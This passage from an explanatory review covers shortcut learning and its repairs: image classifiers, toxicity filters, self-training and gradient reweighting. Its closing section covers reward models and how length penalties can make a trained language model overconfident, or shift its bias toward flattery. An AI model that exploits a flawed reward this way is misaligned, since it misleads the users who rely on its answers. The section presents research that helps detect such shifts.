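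| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% | 58.7% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% | 84.8% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% | 85.2% |
| Everyone | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% | 83.2% |

Removing the feature lowered the overall score by one point, because the two groups that match the stereotype are larger. Whether this counts as a loss depends on the intended task. Earrings and lipstick are linked in the test pictures just as they are in the training pictures, so a model that uses the link scores higher overall. When Khani and Liang counted a picture as correct only if the answer was right for both values of the earrings feature, the model that used the feature scored 66.7%.

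They also removed 17 identity terms, such as "gay", from a filter for toxic comments. Overall accuracy fell from 90.1% to 89.0%. For harmless comments, the gap between the terms with the highest and lowest accuracy shrank from 20.5 points to 1.8. Accuracy on harmless comments containing "gay" rose by 19 points, but accuracy on toxic ones containing it fell by 40. Some of the lost accuracy may have come only from matching biased labels, because annotators had marked comments such as "username is gay" as toxic.

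Removing hair colour as an input had a small effect on the lipstick model's reliance on a second spurious feature, earrings. Under the stricter earrings test, the model's accuracy fell by 16.8 points without hair colour and 15.4 points with it. In a separate experiment with handwritten digits, the gap between models with and without a feature shrank as the training set grew, which suggests that removing a feature does harm mainly when data is scarce.

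Self-training keeps the benefit of the feature without needing it later:

1. Train a model with the spurious feature on the labelled examples.
2. Use that model to label a large collection of unlabelled examples.
3. Train a second model, which never receives the feature, on both sets.

In the two-feature example with α = 1, the second model learns to predict 2z₁ + z₂ from the core features alone. It keeps the useful guess about z₂, and changing s doesn't affect its answer. In theory, it also copies every mistake the first model makes, but on CelebA it scored 58.7% on people who wore only earrings, compared with 33.3% for the first model. Khani and Liang don't explain the difference.

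A weak shortcut may even help a network learn the intended rule. In *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024) trained networks to recognise squares, ovals and hearts, and varied how often each shape appeared in its own part of the picture. They tested the networks on pictures where position had no relation to shape. Networks trained with a weak link between position and shape, including one that held for about 60% of pictures, did better than those trained with none. A strong link pushed accuracy towards chance. The researchers suspect that the extra signal makes training easier, but they didn't test this.

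### Balancing away knowledge

Balancing can also remove information that a model needs. The earlier objection from Schwartz and Stanovsky, that complete balancing leaves nothing to learn, applies even with two inputs. Suppose the answer is 1 if exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. Each input is balanced by itself, but a model can still learn the rule from the pair. Balancing the pairs too means adding each case again with the opposite answer, which erases the rule. In language, balancing can also erase useful defaults, such as the assumption that an elephant is taller than a zebra.

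Designers often balance data by discarding every example that an existing model finds easy. A stronger model can exploit subtler patterns, so the designers of the next dataset discard more. Schwartz and Stanovsky describe an arms race in which scores on two tests of common sense rose from 47% to 93% (HellaSwag) and from 79% to 90% (WinoGrande). They attribute the gains to models finding increasingly subtle correlations, but the models may also have become better at the tasks.

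They still see a use for balancing, which removes some bad correlations and can improve generalisation. For example, designers can pair each question about a picture with a second picture that has a different answer. When there is too little context to support an answer, they would rather train models to abstain or ask for more information.

### Suppressing one shortcut and strengthening another

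Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, tested what happens when pictures contain two shortcuts. They pasted cars onto city or country backgrounds and added a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The task was to tell city cars from country cars. In training, the background and the object each matched the type of car 95% of the time, independently of each other, so both failed to match it in the same picture only once in 400 pictures.

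The figures below are percentage-point drops from the model's accuracy on pictures distributed like the training set. Group DRO gives more weight to whichever group of examples the model handles worst, and CutMix pastes part of one training picture into another.

| Training method | Background misleading | Object misleading | Both misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| CutMix | 45.0 | 4.8 | 86.5 |
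| Group DRO with object labels | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO with background labels | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO with both sets of labels | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

When Group DRO had labels only for the object, it nearly eliminated the accuracy drop from misleading objects but doubled the drop from misleading backgrounds. With labels only for the background, the reverse happened. Both versions still did better than ordinary training on the hardest pictures, where both cues were misleading, so suppressing one shortcut helped more than relying more on the other hurt. CutMix did worse than ordinary training on those pictures.

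A model can split its reliance between two shortcuts, as the weights are split in Khani and Liang's example. In *MiMu* (2025), image classifiers trained with both a misleading background and a misleading watermark relied less on the background than those trained with the misleading background alone. Removing the watermark would presumably make the classifiers rely more on the background again.

The evidence from ordinary photographs is weaker. Li and colleagues found that ImageNet classifiers associate a watermark with cartons, because many training pictures of cartons contain one. Adding the watermark to every test picture lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. Training on pictures with altered textures made the network depend less on texture, but the watermark then raised accuracy on cartons by 36 points instead of 30, which the researchers count as stronger reliance on it. ImageNet's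 test set has only 50 pictures per class, so that difference is three pictures. Many of the other increases they report on ImageNet are less than 10% of the original effect.

The proposed remedy, the Last Layer Ensemble, trains a separate final layer for each way of altering the pictures. Another small classifier estimates which kind of change a new picture contains and weights the layers accordingly. This reduced reliance on both shortcuts in the car pictures and on all three tested on ImageNet, but lowered ordinary ImageNet accuracy by 0.1 points. Developers also have to know in advance what kinds of shortcut to expect.

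### Learning how far to trust an unstable cue

A model can still use a cue whose meaning changes between settings. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) presents a method, Stable Feature Boosting, that uses a stable cue to work out what an unstable one means in a new setting. The method needs only unlabelled examples from that setting.

Suppose the task is to sort handwritten digits into low (0 to 4) and high (5 to 9), and the classes are equally common. Shape is right 75% of the time everywhere. Colour was more reliable than shape in training, with red usually meaning "high". In the new setting, only 10% of red digits are high and 90% of green ones are, but nobody has told the model. The method works as follows:

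1. Give each new picture a provisional label from its shape alone. This is the probability that the digit is high, either 0.75 or 0.25.
2. Estimate how these labels behave. Among digits that really are high, they average 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625. Among low digits, they average 0.375.
3. Average the provisional labels for each colour. For red digits the result is 0.1 × 0.625 + 0.9 × 0.375 = 0.4.
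4. Correct for the errors in the provisional labels. If p is the true share of red digits that are high, then 0.625p + 0.375(1 − p) = 0.4, so p = 0.1.
5. Combine the two cues by multiplying their odds. If the shape suggests "high" and the digit is red, the odds are 3 × 1/9 = 1/3, a probability of 0.25.

The model doesn't need the true labels in step 2, because it can calculate both averages from the shape probabilities. Without the correction in step 4, the figure of 0.4 makes red look almost uninformative. After the correction, the model follows colour when the two cues conflict and is right 90% of the time, compared with 75% when it uses shape alone.

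In the experiment with coloured digits, a network trained in the ordinary way scored 27.9% in the changed setting because it kept using colour in the old way. The stable predictor scored 70.6%, and adapting the use of colour raised this to 88.1%. A model trained on labelled examples from the new setting scored 89.9%.

The guarantee requires that shape keep its meaning, that it be at least somewhat informative, and that shape and colour be independent given the true class. As with the five cues, shared failures are a problem. If colour tends to mislead on the same digits as shape, the provisional labels will hide colour's errors. The method still raised accuracy from 74.9% to 88.6% on artificial data that violated the independence condition. Gains were only two to three points on a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and all the methods did about equally well on a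 set of medical images. Developers also have to find a stable cue first, and the methods for finding one have a mixed record.

### Repairs that cost little

Some targeted repairs reduce reliance on bad cues with almost no loss of accuracy. SpuFix, described earlier, removes a spurious component's positive contribution to a class score. Neuhaus and colleagues found these components in one network, but the repair also works in others. For each component, SpuFix finds the direction in the new network's internal features that varies most closely with it across the training pictures of that class, then removes any positive contribution along that direction. It requires no retraining or new labels.

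On a test of pictures that show only the cue, SpuFix raised the average AUC of one strong classifier, VOLO-D5, from 0.882 to 0.907 and left its ordinary accuracy at 87.1%. None of the strong classifiers listed lost more than 0.1 points of accuracy, but several improved only slightly on the cue test. One CLIP model, for example, went from 0.912 to 0.914. SpuFix may avoid the whac-a-mole problem because the network's other weights stay fixed, so the network cannot learn a replacement shortcut. However, SpuFix does nothing about cues that nobody has identified.

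Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models*, report much larger gains by changing training itself. Their method computes the gradient of the loss for each training example, which is the direction in which that example would move the model's weights. It calculates two quantities. A is the similarity between this direction and the one that would improve results on a separate validation set, and R is the share of the gradient that comes from the final answer instead of the reasoning steps. The example then gets a score and a weight:

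S = max(0, 0.3 − A) + max(0, R − 0.5) and w = e^(−3S)

An example with A = −0.1 and R = 0.7 has a score of 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 and a weight of about 0.17, so it counts roughly a sixth as much as an unsuspicious one. For suspicious examples with A below 0.3, the method also removes the part of the gradient that lies along the validation direction. This makes sense when A is negative, because that part moves the model the wrong way, but when A is between 0 and 0.3, the removed part would have helped.

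The method raised average accuracy on three reasoning tasks from 68.8% with ordinary training to 92.5%, compared with 76.0% for the best rival method. On questions where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, it raised accuracy from 19.4% to 87.9%, while either half of the method alone reached only about 40%.

Those tasks are artificial, though, and the model has 3.2 million parameters, which is tiny for a language model. One task is to decide whether a + b is at least 10, and the shortcut is to check only whether a is at least 5. In training, 70% of the examples follow the shortcut rule and 30% the true one, while all 500 validation examples follow the true rule. The method therefore gets a clear indication of the intended rule that ordinary training lacks. The results show that a small trusted set can redirect training, but developers of larger models would first have to build a validation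 set free of the shortcuts they worry about.

### Length and confidence in reward models

Developers of language models face the same problem when they use a *reward model*, which scores responses as a stand-in for human judgement. The language model then learns to write responses that score well. Reward models often treat length as a sign of quality, so an obvious fix is to penalise length. But a longer answer can be better because it is more complete. *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) describes the bias as a mistaken assumption that people always prefer longer responses. It reports that earlier fixes made reward models less accurate by neglecting the legitimate influence of length. The paper's method adapts the correction and reduces verbosity while improving overall quality.

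A cruder correction can also work. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) estimates the average reward for responses of similar length and subtracts it. This also removes some legitimate signal if longer answers are better on average. Even so, scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, rose by an average of 3.11 points across 33 models.

The direction of the bias can also vary. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) found that existing reward models were markedly biased against longer responses in mathematical reasoning. A penalty on long answers would make that bias worse. The paper instead trains a reward model to separate the features that should affect the score from those that shouldn't, which made its scores much less sensitive to length.

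*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) trains a reward model without naming the bad cues. A language model first lists the qualities that make an answer good. The reward model is then trained on pairs of responses that differ in just one of those qualities, and on pairs labelled as ties because they differ only in irrelevant ways. Average accuracy on RewardBench rose by up to 5.4%, with the largest gain, 13.18%, on safety.

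Gains on such a benchmark don't show how a language model will behave after training on the repaired reward. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model with the reward

reward = score − λ × (number of tokens) / 100

With λ = 4, the penalty subtracted 4 points for every hundred tokens. This shortened responses as intended, but the model also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. With λ = 0, neither confidence nor accuracy changed, so the penalty caused the change. Perhaps the model shortened its responses by leaving out expressions of uncertainty.

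The usual test can miss this because it scores a fixed collection of responses. Suppose developers measure how strongly the reward depends on length in that collection and subtract exactly that amount. The repair passes because the dependence in the collection is zero by construction. But training then moves the language model towards responses that may be quite different from those in the collection, and the reward can favour confidence or flattery among them. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed only on the collection can distinguish a successful repair from one that shifts the bias or lowers quality, even if the testers know the true quality of every response in it.

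This is in some tension with *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, in which Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) prove that the legitimate factors behind a response can be recovered from data, given assumptions about how those factors and the spurious ones generate the text. Lamparth and colleagues doubt that preference data can ever justify the assumptions needed to separate causes from correlates.

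Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published works on repairing such biases and found that none reported enough evidence to rule out a shifted bias. The repairs may still have worked, since few of those researchers would have known to look for a shift. Lamparth and colleagues recommend optimising at least two language models against the repaired reward, then measuring the length, confidence, flattery and correctness of the models' responses.
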